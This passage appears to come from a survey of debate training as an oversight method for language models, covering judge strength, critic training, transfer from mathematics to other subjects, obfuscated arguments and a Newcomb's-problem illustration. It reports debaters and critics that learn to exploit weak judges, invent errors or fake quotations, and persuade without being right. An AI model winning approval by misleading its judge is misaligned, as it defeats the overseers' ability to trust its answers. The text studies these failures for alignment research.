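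### Strong judges leave less for debate to recover

Wells and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same Qwen model as the judge. This model could already distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training. This time, debate, judge-only training and verifiable-reward training gave similar results.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found much the same without debate. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on MATH, using the verdicts of a judge about 15 times its size. They had adjusted the judge's confidence with 1,024 labelled solutions, but it had no access to the answers to the training problems. On 500 held-out problems, the small model improved from 72.2 to 76.8 percent. Training on the answer key brought it to 76.9 percent, while random rewards added less than a percentage point. When they trained it only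 on problems it usually failed, the judge's verdicts brought it to 74.1 percent and the answer key to 75.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 4.7-point gap that Kenton and colleagues set out to close therefore depends partly on how weak they made the judge. Similarly, with untrained debaters, a critic helped little when judges could find the errors themselves. In tests of transfer, the same debate training could look useful in one subject and useless in another simply because the judge knows the second subject better.

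### Whether the critic has to improve too

A critic might help even if it has not been trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested this in 2026 by choosing among drafts instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker model scored each pair of solution and critique. The group then calculated which solution a proposer would submit if it drew n drafts and kept the one with the best score. Larger values of n stand in for more training.

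They didn't need to make the draws, because the probabilities follow from the ranking. If N drafts are ranked from worst to best, the probability of submitting the draft in place k is:

- (k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above k, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. With 50 drafts and ten draws, the probability of selecting the top draft is 1 − (49/50)^10, or about 18 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single draw. The critic's ranking is reversed, since its best critique is the one that most lowers the proposer's score. The researchers could therefore strengthen either player separately, which is hard when both share one set of weights.

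The study used 28 questions from three sources: programming problems, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the answers worse. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this, but choosing the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks. Letting the proposer reply helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs.

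A better critic did matter on some individual questions. Stronger critiques helped on about half of the programming problems because they gave a specific input that made the program fail. On one problem, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and choosing more persuasive critiques lowered accuracy.

These results conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate with an untrained critic did no better than judge-only training. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The results may differ because a long training run gives the proposer time to find a fixed critic's weaknesses, while choosing among ten or twenty drafts does not. Neither result is strong, since Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs and Arcadia Alignment's method could not reliably detect small benefits from a better critic.

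Arcadia Alignment points out that its method can't show whether gains on one question generalize to others, because it picks the best drafts for each question separately, without training a model. Its results can still help researchers choose a form of debate.

### Why a small gap in reward says little about generalization

Kenton and colleagues also found that when a model trained on the judge's verdicts, with or without a critic, its rewards on training and validation problems stayed fairly close, whereas under verifiable-reward training they drifted much further apart. The contrast was even stronger with a training set one-fifth the size. At first glance, these results might suggest that a judge's verdicts teach more general skills than an answer key does.

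But the rewards measure different things. Verifiable-reward training rewards accuracy, so a gap means the model does better on problems it has practised. Training with a judge rewards approval, which a model can also win by methods that work on any problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill varies more with the question. If so, the small gap in training with a judge partly reflects how easily persuasion generalizes. Verifiable-reward training also had the best validation accuracy despite its larger gap. Kenton and colleagues say they do not yet understand the cause.

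The validation problems also come from the same pool as the training problems, so even good results on them don't show how well the model would do in another subject or question format.

If persuasion generalizes more easily than mathematical skill, a model could keep winning a judge's approval in a new subject even if its advantage in accuracy doesn't carry over. This is another reason to test a proposer by checking its answers against an answer key.

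### Answering and criticizing can improve separately

The debate game gives the proposer and the critic different incentives. Solving the problem is often the proposer's easiest way to win, while the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even if it is correct. At the peak of debate training, about three quarters of the proposer's solutions to validation problems were correct. If the share was similar in training, the critic mostly practiced attacking correct solutions, in which an honest critic would have found little to criticize.

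In an extreme example from Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's answers improved a good deal without good criticism. They told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, told the critic to mislead the judge, and weakened the judge. The proposer soon stopped following its instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as in debates without those instructions. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge became less reliable.

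The two roles also stopped improving at different times. Win rates in self-play can hide this, so Kenton and colleagues tested each version of the proposer against earlier and later versions of the critic. The proposer seemed to improve for about the first 40 percent of training, and the critic for only the first 25 percent.

The critic stopped early even though it was able to learn more. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to mark solutions correctly on new problems reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it learned slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Recognizing an error and convincing a judge of it seem to be separate skills, and ordinary debate training doesn't directly reward the critic for either.

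Research on critics outside debate supports the same conclusion. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small critic on grade-school mathematics and had another model revise its answers using the critiques. When the critic's reward depended only on the revised answers, its advice became more helpful, but it did not get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some versions of this reward made the critic too cautious, so that it left errors alone, while another made it too aggressive and led the other model to change correct answers to wrong ones. Xi and colleagues got better results by rewarding the critic first for judging answers correctly and only then for useful advice.

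Practice at criticism can't simply replace practice at answering, either. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a model that learned only to judge programs did worse at writing them than a model that practised writing them. A model that practised both did best, scoring 2.4 points higher on a set of programming problems than the one that practised only writing. This supports the earlier suggestion that some of the proposer's improvement comes from practising as critic. Giving the critic its own weights could test this, though Kenton and colleagues note that it would double the memory required.

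A model might give better answers in a new subject but write useless critiques there. It might also remain a persuasive critic after it no longer answers better, especially if the judge has the same weaknesses in every subject. Carro and colleagues discuss the results of both Wells and Kenton and call debate training promising, but they still consider the exploitation of judges an open problem.

### All of these models stayed within mathematics

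| Study | Task | Judge | What the researchers improved | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | A smaller model from the same family | Proposer and critic | A random half of the same pool |
| Wells and colleagues | Competition mathematics | A much smaller model, or the same model | Proposer and critic | Held-out problems from the same dataset |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Competition mathematics | A much larger model | Proposer, with no critic | Held-out problems from the same dataset, plus two AIME papers |
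| Arcadia Alignment | Programming, grid puzzles and Lean proofs | Weaker models | The choice of drafts, with no training | The same questions |

None of the trained models answered questions from outside mathematics, a limitation that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their study. Arcadia Alignment covered more kinds of task but did not update its models' weights, so the models could not transfer what they learned from one task to another. Other researchers, using different training methods, have trained models through debate on mathematics and tested them on other subjects.

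A test of the Google DeepMind models on a new subject would need to detect a small effect. If half of the 2.1-point gain carried over, the debate-trained model would beat the judge-only model by about one point. At about 75 percent accuracy, each model would have to give about 15,000 independent answers for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. A comparison late in training would need far fewer answers, because by then judge-only training has made that model's answers worse. But the difference might mean only that the critic had prevented this decline, without teaching the proposer anything useful in the new subject.

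## Models trained through debate on mathematics and tested on other subjects

The models that trained against an opponent and a judge in 2026 answered only mathematics questions. Other researchers have trained models on mathematics through a different kind of debate and then tested them on commonsense, science and medicine. These are the most direct tests so far of whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects.

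In most of this work, debate is cooperative. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the most common final answer becomes the group's. No copy has to defend an assigned side or convince a judge. The reward comes from an answer key or from agreement within the group, so a copy can gain by giving up a wrong answer, whereas conceding in an adversarial debate usually means losing.

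A model trained this way may get better at solving problems or at telling good solutions from bad ones, but it gets no practice at persuading a weaker judge. The results are therefore stronger evidence about proposers and critics than about debaters.

### How the exchange enters training

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues describe self-debate reinforcement learning (SDRL), which adds a second turn to ordinary training on mathematics problems:

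1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. Each earns +1 if its final answer matches the key and −1 if it doesn't. The training program skips problems where all eight are right or all are wrong.
2. The program picks two of the eight solutions, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. The model reads one of them as its own earlier answer and the other as the work of another agent. The prompt tells it to list the points of conflict, find the faulty steps, and then defend its answer or switch.
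4. The model writes four or eight new solutions, which earn rewards in the same way.
5. The program updates the model's weights using the solutions from both turns.

The program shuffles the order of the two most common answers when it pairs them. The most common answer is more often right, so without shuffling, the model could learn to favor whichever came first.

The baseline is a model trained with DAPO on the same mathematics problems, without the second turn. Both models are graded against the same answer key, so this is close to the matched training that a test of transfer needs.

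Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models without an answer key. In their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The majority's final answer serves as the label. Preference training, such as DPO, then teaches the model to favor responses that reached this answer over responses that did not.

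The majority can be wrong. In one example, a driver has used 4 gallons of fuel over 100 miles and wants to know how far she can drive on a 12-gallon tank. One copy of the model correctly answered 300 miles, but the other two answered 48, which became the consensus. Training on that debate would have taught the model to prefer the wrong answer. But across 742 problems, 68.0 percent of the majority's responses were correct, compared with 28.1 percent of the minority's, so the labels were usually helpful.

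Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, kept even less of the debate. Their agents criticize their own reasoning and that of two others until they agree or run out of rounds. A single model then trains on the questions alone, with the group's answer as its target:

- reward = 2.0 × (1 if the answer matches the group's, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × format score + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

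A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens earns 2 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 2.68 if it matches the group's answer and 0.68 if it doesn't. Up to a third of the maximum reward depends on layout and brevity, which could improve scores on almost any benchmark. The model never reads another agent's answer during training, so the debate only produces the labels.

### Why reading another answer might help

Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of when an exchange should help. It treats a model's belief as a number of points spread over the possible answers. In each round, the model adds points for the answers its peers gave, and further points based on its own critique of their reasoning. If the peers are on average no better than the model, the expected share of points on the correct answer changes as follows:

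- new share = old share + δ ÷ (S + C)

S is the number of points before the round and C is the number added during it. The critique advantage, δ, is the average number of points the critique adds to the correct answer, minus the number it would add if it only followed the model's existing belief.

Suppose a model has 10 points, 5 of them on the correct answer. Its peers add 5 more, half of them to the correct answer. Its critique then adds 2 points, of which 1.5 go to the correct answer on average. If the critique had followed the model's existing belief, 1 point would have gone there, so the difference, δ, is 0.5. The correct answer's share rises from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.5/17, or about 0.53. If δ stays the same, another round adds 0.5/24, or about 0.02, because each new point counts for less as the total grows.

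If δ is zero, discussion changes nothing on average, and the group might as well vote immediately. This is a clear reason to train the critique. But we can't use this argument to predict transfer, because it only applies if training has made δ positive on the test questions. A model that has learned to find algebra mistakes might have no such advantage on a question about medicine.

### Small gains on commonsense and medicine

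Liu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on four datasets from outside mathematics. CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday situations. In HellaSwag, models must identify how a short passage continues. In HH-RLHF, they must identify which of two AI responses people preferred. The fourth dataset is the professional-medicine part of MMLU. In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy of a majority vote before any discussion, and the second is the accuracy after one round of debate.

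| Test | DAPO, no debate turns | SDRL, random pairs | SDRL, two most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 82.2 → 82.4 | 83.3 → 85.3 | 82.9 → 83.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.8 → 77.4 | 79.7 → 78.8 | 80.6 → 79.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 43.7 → 40.9 | 46.0 → 46.1 | 49.5 → 48.9 |
| Professional medicine | 81.9 → 82.2 | 83.2 → 84.0 | 81.4 → 83.0 |
| Average | 71.9 → 70.7 | 73.1 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.8 |

The best average before discussion is 1.7 points above the baseline, and the best average after discussion is 3.1 points above it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the debating ability learned in mathematics can transfer to broader reasoning.

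Most of this gain comes from HH-RLHF, where it is hardest to interpret because every model scored below the 50 percent expected from choosing between two responses at random. The version with the best averages scored 49.5 percent, compared with the baseline's 43.7, which only brought it closer to chance. On the other three tests, its average advantage over the baseline shrinks to 0.3 points before discussion and 1.4 after it. The version trained on random pairs does slightly better on those tests, with advantages of 0.8 points before discussion and 2.0 after it.

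Much of the SDRL models' advantage over the baseline after debate also comes from the baseline's scores falling during discussion. Outside mathematics, the baseline lost 1.2 points on average when its copies exchanged answers, while the two SDRL versions gained 0.5 and 0.2. The training therefore mostly kept discussion from lowering scores, and SDRL models that voted without exchanging answers would have done nearly as well. In mathematics, discussion added between 1.7 and 4.9 points for the models trained on the two most common answers.

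Some transfer may still have occurred. After discussion, both SDRL versions beat the baseline on all four tests, and the CommonsenseQA result with random pairs is fairly large. But Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these tests and don't specify which of their three base models took them. In mathematics, the gain over DAPO after debate was 2.2, 4.8 or 8.0 points depending on the base model, so a gain of 3.1 elsewhere could be less than half the mathematics gain or larger than it.

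### Large gains that start below chance

MACA's gains look much more impressive. Samanta and colleagues used it to train small models on three mathematics datasets, and they report in their abstract that scores rose by 16.3 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and by 11.6 points on CommonsenseQA.

With training, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's GPQA score rose from about 0.4 to 16.7 percent, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 0.7 to 11.4 percent. Both trained models still scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options in the required format.

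A model can score this far below chance only if most of its responses don't count as answers. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the marking program accepted only answers inside a particular box command. When Samanta and colleagues doubled the limit to 512 tokens, the untrained models scored 12.5 and 9.2 percent, and the trained versions both scored 23.7 percent. Even 23.7 percent is slightly below chance, so the GPQA result is not evidence that the models learned to reason about science.

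Samanta and colleagues investigated the effect of formatting. On CommonsenseQA, the Qwen model's accuracy rose by 59.6 points, from 3.8 to 63.4 percent. Before training, 38.8 percent of its responses gave the correct answer in the wrong format, and afterwards only 0.6 percent did. Better formatting therefore accounts for 38.2 points, leaving 21.4. In a separate analysis, they attribute 18.6 points to responses that had previously hit the length limit. The two effects probably overlap, so better reasoning accounts for somewhere between 2.8 and 21.4 points.

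The Llama model's gain on CommonsenseQA is more convincing. Its score rose from 53.0 percent, already well above the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options, to 64.0 percent. Formatting accounts for 5.6 of those 11 points and lack of room for at most 1.2, so perhaps 4 or 5 points reflect better answers.

One of the training datasets, MathQA, is multiple choice and has the same prompt that Samanta and colleagues used for GPQA and CommonsenseQA, so the question format wasn't entirely new to models trained on it. The Qwen model gained 54.0 points on CommonsenseQA after training on MathQA alone, compared with 19.8 after training on MATH, where it had to supply a number. Practice at picking a letter and putting it in a box may explain much of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because training on grade-school problems with numerical answers still produced a gain of 43.0 points.

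### New benchmarks that are still mathematics

*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* reports an average gain of 5.8 points "on all other benchmarks", which it presents as strong generalization across domains. In the detailed results, this number is the average gain on one benchmark, GSM-Plus, after training on GSM8K. Both are mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and GSM-Plus consists of harder, adversarial ones. The gains listed for the six models on GSM-Plus average 5.1 points, not 5.8.

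The gains were smaller on questions from other subjects. The six models trained on GSM8K gained an average of about 2 points across three tests: 1.7 on ARC-Easy and 2.5 on ARC-Challenge, which are both sets of school science questions, and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA.

Individual results varied a lot around that average. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.7 points on ARC-Challenge. The smallest Qwen model gained 9.2 points on GSM-Plus, its training task, but lost 1.6 on ARC-Easy and 2.2 on CommonsenseQA. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble reconciling new skills with existing knowledge.

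Researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution" for fairly modest changes. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) trained pairs of models to debate problems from MATH over two rounds, then had them debate for up to five rounds. Its out-of-distribution tests ranged from grade-school to olympiad-level math problems. These tests measure whether debate training transfers to easier and harder problems and to longer debates, but not whether it transfers to another subject.

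In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained their system, DEAR, separately for different subjects. DEAR leaves the debating copies of the language model unchanged and trains two small controllers. One decides which answers each copy reads, and the other adjusts how random the copy's next response will be. Both work from the similarity between the copies' answers, which Wu and colleagues consider independent of the task, so the controllers might well transfer to other subjects. But the main results use controllers trained on grade-school mathematics for the mathematics tests and controllers trained on science questions for the general tests. They don't include results for the mathematics controllers on the general tests.

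### Debate or more reinforcement learning

Even a real gain in a new subject might come from further training in general rather than from debate. Further training can make a model more concise, more careful or better at following a format. The three projects that tested another subject differ in how well they rule out this explanation.

| Study | Training task | Reward | Tests outside mathematics | Control on those tests | Gain |
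|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Self-Debate* | Mathematics problems | Answer key | Commonsense, passage endings, preferences, medicine | The same training without debate turns | 1.7 points before discussion, 3.1 after |
| Samanta and colleagues | Three mathematics datasets | Agreement with the majority after debate | GPQA and CommonsenseQA | Labels from the answer key | Qwen: 16.3 and 59.6 points; Llama: 10.7 and 11.0 |
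| Srivastava and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | Agreement with the group, format and brevity | School science and CommonsenseQA | The model before training | About 2 points |

The gains in the last column are not comparable, because the first row's is measured against a model that also had reinforcement learning and the other two against a model that had none.

SDRL has the best control, but its second turn adds training steps, so the SDRL models had more practice than the baseline. To check whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues stopped one SDRL run after 125 rounds of sampling and compared it with a baseline trained for 200. On mathematics, the shorter run scored 51.8 percent before debate, against the baseline's 52.8, and 55.8 percent after debate, against 52.9. Extra training therefore can't explain why the SDRL models make better use of debate, but it might explain why their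 answers before debate are better. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this check outside mathematics.

The second turn also combines several kinds of practice. A model may benefit from comparing any two solutions, whether or not the prompt presents them as the views of disagreeing agents. Prompting alone doesn't seem to replace this training, though. When Liu and colleagues told both models to reflect or to verify before revising, the SDRL model still scored about 5 to 7 points higher on mathematics after discussion.

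In MACA's control experiment, models trained on labels from the answer key instead of the majority did about equally well on the new subjects. With DPO, for example, the Llama model reached 64.0 percent on CommonsenseQA with the majority's labels and 62.4 percent with the key's, and on GPQA it reached 11.4 and 11.6 percent. The majority's labels can therefore be used when no answer key is available. The result also suggests that the gains on other subjects came from preference training in general, with little contribution from debate. However, the comparison changes only the source of the labels, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the copies had never read each other's answers.

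Samanta and colleagues ran that second comparison only on mathematics. They trained some models on a majority vote taken before any discussion. On MATH, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 36.0 to 39.7 percent with these labels and to 53.1 percent with the labels and context from debate, so the debate clearly helped there. Testing the same two models on CommonsenseQA would have been an easy way to find out whether the benefit carried over.

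Srivastava and colleagues have no comparable control. Outside mathematics, they compare each model with itself before training. A model rewarded only for brevity and format might also have gained a point or two on science questions. Another of their experiments suggests that some of the benefit did not require debate. GSM-Plus scores were 4.4 points higher on average after training on every question than after training only on questions the agents had needed to discuss. The full set was also larger, so this doesn't show that the undiscussed questions were better training data.

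*Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* includes a kind of control that these tests lack. To check whether the gains come merely from stronger individual models, it uses a baseline with more standalone training than the debate-trained models received. A similar baseline would be valuable in a test on another subject.

### Self-play on games with fixed rules

Cooperative training lacks the competition that is central to debate as an oversight method. The closest example of adversarial training tested on a different task is *SPIRAL* (2025), in which a language model improves on reasoning benchmarks after self-play on zero-sum games.

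This supports the idea that a model can learn skills that are useful elsewhere by competing against itself. Winning such a game may require planning ahead and anticipating the opponent, and both could plausibly help with other problems.

The games in *SPIRAL* have rules that determine the winner, so a model can't win by fooling a judge with invented quotations, as the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues could. The gains in *SPIRAL* are therefore evidence for self-play with a reliable reward. Self-play with an unreliable judge might teach a different mix of skills, possibly with more persuasion.

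### What a multiple-choice score can show

All the tests outside mathematics in these three studies, except one summarization task, were multiple choice or a choice between two responses. Such tests are convenient because a program can mark them and a group can settle its differences by voting, but for the same reasons they are a poor guide to how well a model argues.

A multiple-choice test records only the final letter. A model can reach the correct one by eliminating bad options, by recalling a fact or through faulty reasoning that happens to work, as in the pilot debates of Elasky and colleagues. Listing the correct answer among four options makes this easier and also gives the model the possible positions. In an open argument, the model has to work out which positions are worth considering, and two answers can differ without either being simply wrong.

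In the summarization test, Liu and colleagues asked their mathematics-trained models to write summaries of news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, rather than choose from given answers, and then to revise them after reading those of other copies. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. The figures below are for ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

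| Training | Before discussion | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no debate turns | 23.8 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| SDRL, random pairs | 23.7 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| SDRL, two most common answers | 24.2 | 23.0 | 21.8 |

The debate-trained models led by at most 0.6 points, and every model's score fell with each round of discussion. The other two versions of ROUGE, which count matching words and matching pairs of words, show the same decline. Liu and colleagues say the gains were small because summarization is open-ended and very different from mathematics with checkable answers. They suggest that such tasks may need debate training closer to the task.

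This is plausible because the training prompt tells the model to look for incorrect steps, hidden assumptions and errors in arithmetic or algebra, and a summary of a news story has few of these. But the falling scores don't prove that the summaries got worse. ROUGE measures similarity to one particular reference, so a summary that adds good points from several others could score lower while becoming more informative. People would have to read the summaries to judge whether they got worse.

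Debate can lower accuracy even in mathematics, as it did for one SDRL model on the fairly easy problems of MATH500. In one example, the task was to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. Some copies of the model wrote long responses that gave only the coefficient of k, 2, and more copies adopted that answer after reading them. Liu and colleagues suspect that long, mistaken responses dominate the text that the copies share. Judges in other experiments also favored longer arguments, so a cooperative group without a judge can have a similar weakness.

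Examining the critiques themselves would test argument better, and Liu and colleagues did this for mathematics. A language model scored critiques on whether they identified the real disagreement, made correct and specific criticisms, and responded sensibly to the other solution. SDRL raised the average total from 3.2 to 3.7 out of 9. The trained copies also switched from a wrong answer to a right one more often (9.4 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for the baseline) and from a right answer to a wrong one less often.

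Researchers could make the same measurements on the medicine questions. A doctor could mark the critiques without knowing which model wrote them, so the study wouldn't rely on another language model to judge them. If the SDRL critiques were still better, the skill would have transferred in a way that multiple-choice accuracy can't show. If they were no better, the extra correct answers probably came from something else the model had learned.

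## From questions with answer keys to open conceptual questions

A doctor can mark a model's critique of a medical answer because medicine supplies most of the facts needed. Nobody can do the same for an open conceptual question, such as what makes a choice rational or what people today owe to people who don't exist yet. These questions have no answer key or fixed list of options, and experts who know all the arguments still disagree. None of the studies described so far tested a debate-trained model on such a question. The nearest experiments used models without debate training on contested questions, so the case for transfer has to rest largely on how debate training works.

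### What disappears with the key

In the setup Bowman described in 2023, a human judge answers a two-choice question. With an open question, someone must first decide which positions are worth debating, and this may be the harder part. *Arguments in Philosophy* (2023), a post on the philosophy blog The Sooty Empiric, points out that many professional philosophers couldn't say offhand how Plato argued for the existence of forms, or Bentham for utilitarianism. The post concludes that stating these positions mattered much more than the particular arguments for them. A debater trained on assigned answers gets no practice at stating a new position. One that chooses its own answer will tend towards whatever the judge finds easiest to accept.

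Without an answer key, developers also can't tell which version of the model to keep, since the reward can rise while the answers get worse. For tasks like these, Kenton and colleagues suggest training a small model with a small judge, and using the verdicts of a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. This would expose tricks that work only on the weaker judge. It would miss mistakes that both judges make, and the stronger judge's verdict on a philosophical question is just another opinion.

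Judges are also harder to train, because there are no correct answers to train them on and a person's verdict on a contested question mostly reflects which view that person holds. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) notes that the usual tests of AI judges reward agreement with the majority of raters and overlook minority views. Debaters trained with a judge tuned to do well on these tests would learn to reach popular conclusions.

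The last difficulty is that a dispute in philosophy can narrow to a principle that the judge has no way to test. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate grew out of attempts to break a complex question into smaller ones that a language model could answer honestly. The prime-counting debate also narrows, but to a single number that the judge can test.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Breaking a question into parts can fail even when the question has a definite answer. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a debater supports a false conclusion with a long argument in which every step looks reasonable. The opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step, and the first debater may not know where it is either.

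A variation on the prime-counting example shows how this can happen. Suppose N is the product of two primes of 300 digits each, and Alice claims that N is itself prime. Bob runs a quick standard test, which proves that N is not prime but doesn't find its factors. Alice defends her claim by splitting it into two statements, that N has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which, because no published method can factor a number like this in a reasonable time. He has to guess, and Alice splits the half he chooses in the same way. After about 1,000 splits, only one possible factor is left, and the judge divides N by it. If Bob guessed wrong even once, the division leaves a remainder and Alice appears to be right.

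Bob could win this debate by showing the judge his test. On a hard question in physics or ethics, he may have only a well-trained sense that the conclusion is wrong, which the judge can't check.

Bob could still point out that long arguments are fragile. If an argument has 100 steps, each 99 percent likely to be true, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is true is only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. But he could say the same about a sound argument of that length, so a judge who accepted this objection would reject good and bad arguments alike.

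The critics in the mathematics and programming experiments had an easier task because their best objections could identify where a solution failed. Practice on such problems teaches a critic to find errors of this kind, but not what to do when it can't find one. Most debate experiments have been too small or too simple to show how often this happens.

Prover–estimator debate, one proposed remedy, does not require the second player to find the flaw. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, the estimator assigns each a probability, and the prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. The method works only if the prover can evaluate the smaller claims correctly and the final answer does not depend on tiny errors in the estimates. The 100-step argument fails the second condition, since lowering each estimate from 99 to 98 percent lowers the probability of the whole argument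 from 37 to 13 percent.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to play this game on tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, yet they present the work as a study of misaligned incentives. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also treats the problem as unsolved. It says debate would need, among other things, a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies.

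### An illustration: one box or two

A debate can run out of checkable claims even when neither debater obfuscates. The invented debate below illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized in 1969.

A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a very reliable predictor guessed what you would do, and it put the million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. The boxes are now sealed.

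Alice, the proposer, says you should take only the closed box. If p is the chance that the predictor guessed correctly, the expected winnings are:

- closed box only = 1,000,000 × p
- both boxes = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − p)

With p at 0.99, these come to $990,000 and $11,000. Taking one box is better whenever p is above 0.5005.

Bob, the critic, says you should take both, because nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box. If q is the chance that it holds the million, the expected winnings are:

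- closed box only = 1,000,000 × q
- both boxes = 1,000,000 × q + 1,000

Both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

The judge can check both calculations and will find no mistake in either. Alice uses evidential decision theory, which lets the probability of the million depend on your choice because the choice is evidence of what the predictor did. Bob uses causal decision theory, which holds that probability fixed because the choice doesn't cause what the predictor did.

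Alice replies that people who take one box usually leave rich. Bob answers that the predictor pays people for being irrational, so their wealth is no sign of good reasoning. He then offers a counterexample in which a gene causes both a love of chewing gum and a fatal throat disease, while gum itself is harmless. Alice's method seems to imply that people shouldn't chew, because chewing is evidence that they have the gene, even though giving up gum can't remove it. Alice says that someone who feels the craving already has the evidence, so chewing adds nothing to it. Bob doubts that this reply works in every such case.

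The debaters have now narrowed their disagreement to one question, which is whether the judge should assess a choice by what it causes or by what it indicates. That is progress, and a reader new to the problem would learn a lot from it. But the remaining question is no easier than the original one, and a more capable judge would face it too.

The two sides also leave out other positions, which a debater has little reason to mention if it wins only when the judge picks its side. One is that it is wise to become a person who takes one box, if you have the chance beforehand, but irrational to take only one once the boxes are in front of you. Another is that "rational" is ambiguous here and each side is right in its own sense.

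Training on this debate could go wrong without any visible sign. Suppose a frozen judge has eight votes and, however good the arguments, gives an average of six to answers that favor one box and two to answers that favor both boxes. If the proposer starts by choosing each answer half the time, its average reward is 0.50, so one-box answers score 0.25 above average and two-box answers 0.25 below. Training would push the proposer towards always choosing one box, and its average reward would climb from 0.50 to 0.75. A developer would see a healthy learning curve, but the curve would look the same if the judge had the opposite leaning and training had pushed the proposer towards two boxes.

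This suggests a test that needs no answer key. One could train two copies of a model with judges that start from opposite views. If each copy comes to agree with its own judge, the training has taught it what the judge thinks. If both copies move to the same answer, the arguments have had at least some influence, though they may have led both copies to the same mistake.

### Which habits would still help

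The quoting that debaters learned on QuALITY should remain useful when a question is about a text, such as whether Hume held a certain view of causation. In Newcomb's problem, the judge already has every relevant fact, so quotes can't supply missing ones. A program could confirm that Nozick wrote a sentence about the two boxes, but the sentence might be mistaken. A debater that kept quoting would mostly be appealing to authority, and a "verified" label might make the appeal more persuasive than it should be.

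Counterexamples transfer better, though they prove less on conceptual questions. One failing input proves that a program is wrong, but the chewing-gum case shows at most that a general rule has an unwelcome consequence. Alice can deny that the rule has this consequence, narrow the rule, or accept the consequence and keep the rule. How much the counterexample should count against her is a matter of judgment, so a critic may do well with cases that sound absurd, whether or not they are relevant.

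Pointing to a faulty step is the habit most likely to remain useful for finding the truth, because philosophical arguments also contain ordinary mistakes of logic and arithmetic. If Alice had said that taking one box is better whenever the predictor does better than chance, Bob could correctly object that the threshold is 50.05 percent. The judge could check this, but it would barely affect the dispute. Even a serious error shows only that one argument for a position fails, and there may be better ones. If the judge's vote depends on the conclusion, a good objection to a bad argument will train the proposer away from a view that may be right.

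Open questions could suit this skill better in one way, because the critic's objections would bear directly on what the judge is assessing. In the mathematics experiments, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who finds a flaw in the reasoning may then have to solve the problem alone, which is much harder than recognizing the flaw. A philosophical essay has no final answer to check against a key, so a judge could reward sound reasoning itself.

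Some objections the critic learned to make in mathematics are neither clearly argument nor clearly pressure. Kenton and colleagues found that it complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won it a few votes but rarely a majority. In philosophy, pointing out an ambiguity may be the best contribution to a debate. But it is also an easy way to attack almost any claim, since most interesting terms are a little vague and there is no answer key to show that the objection was irrelevant.

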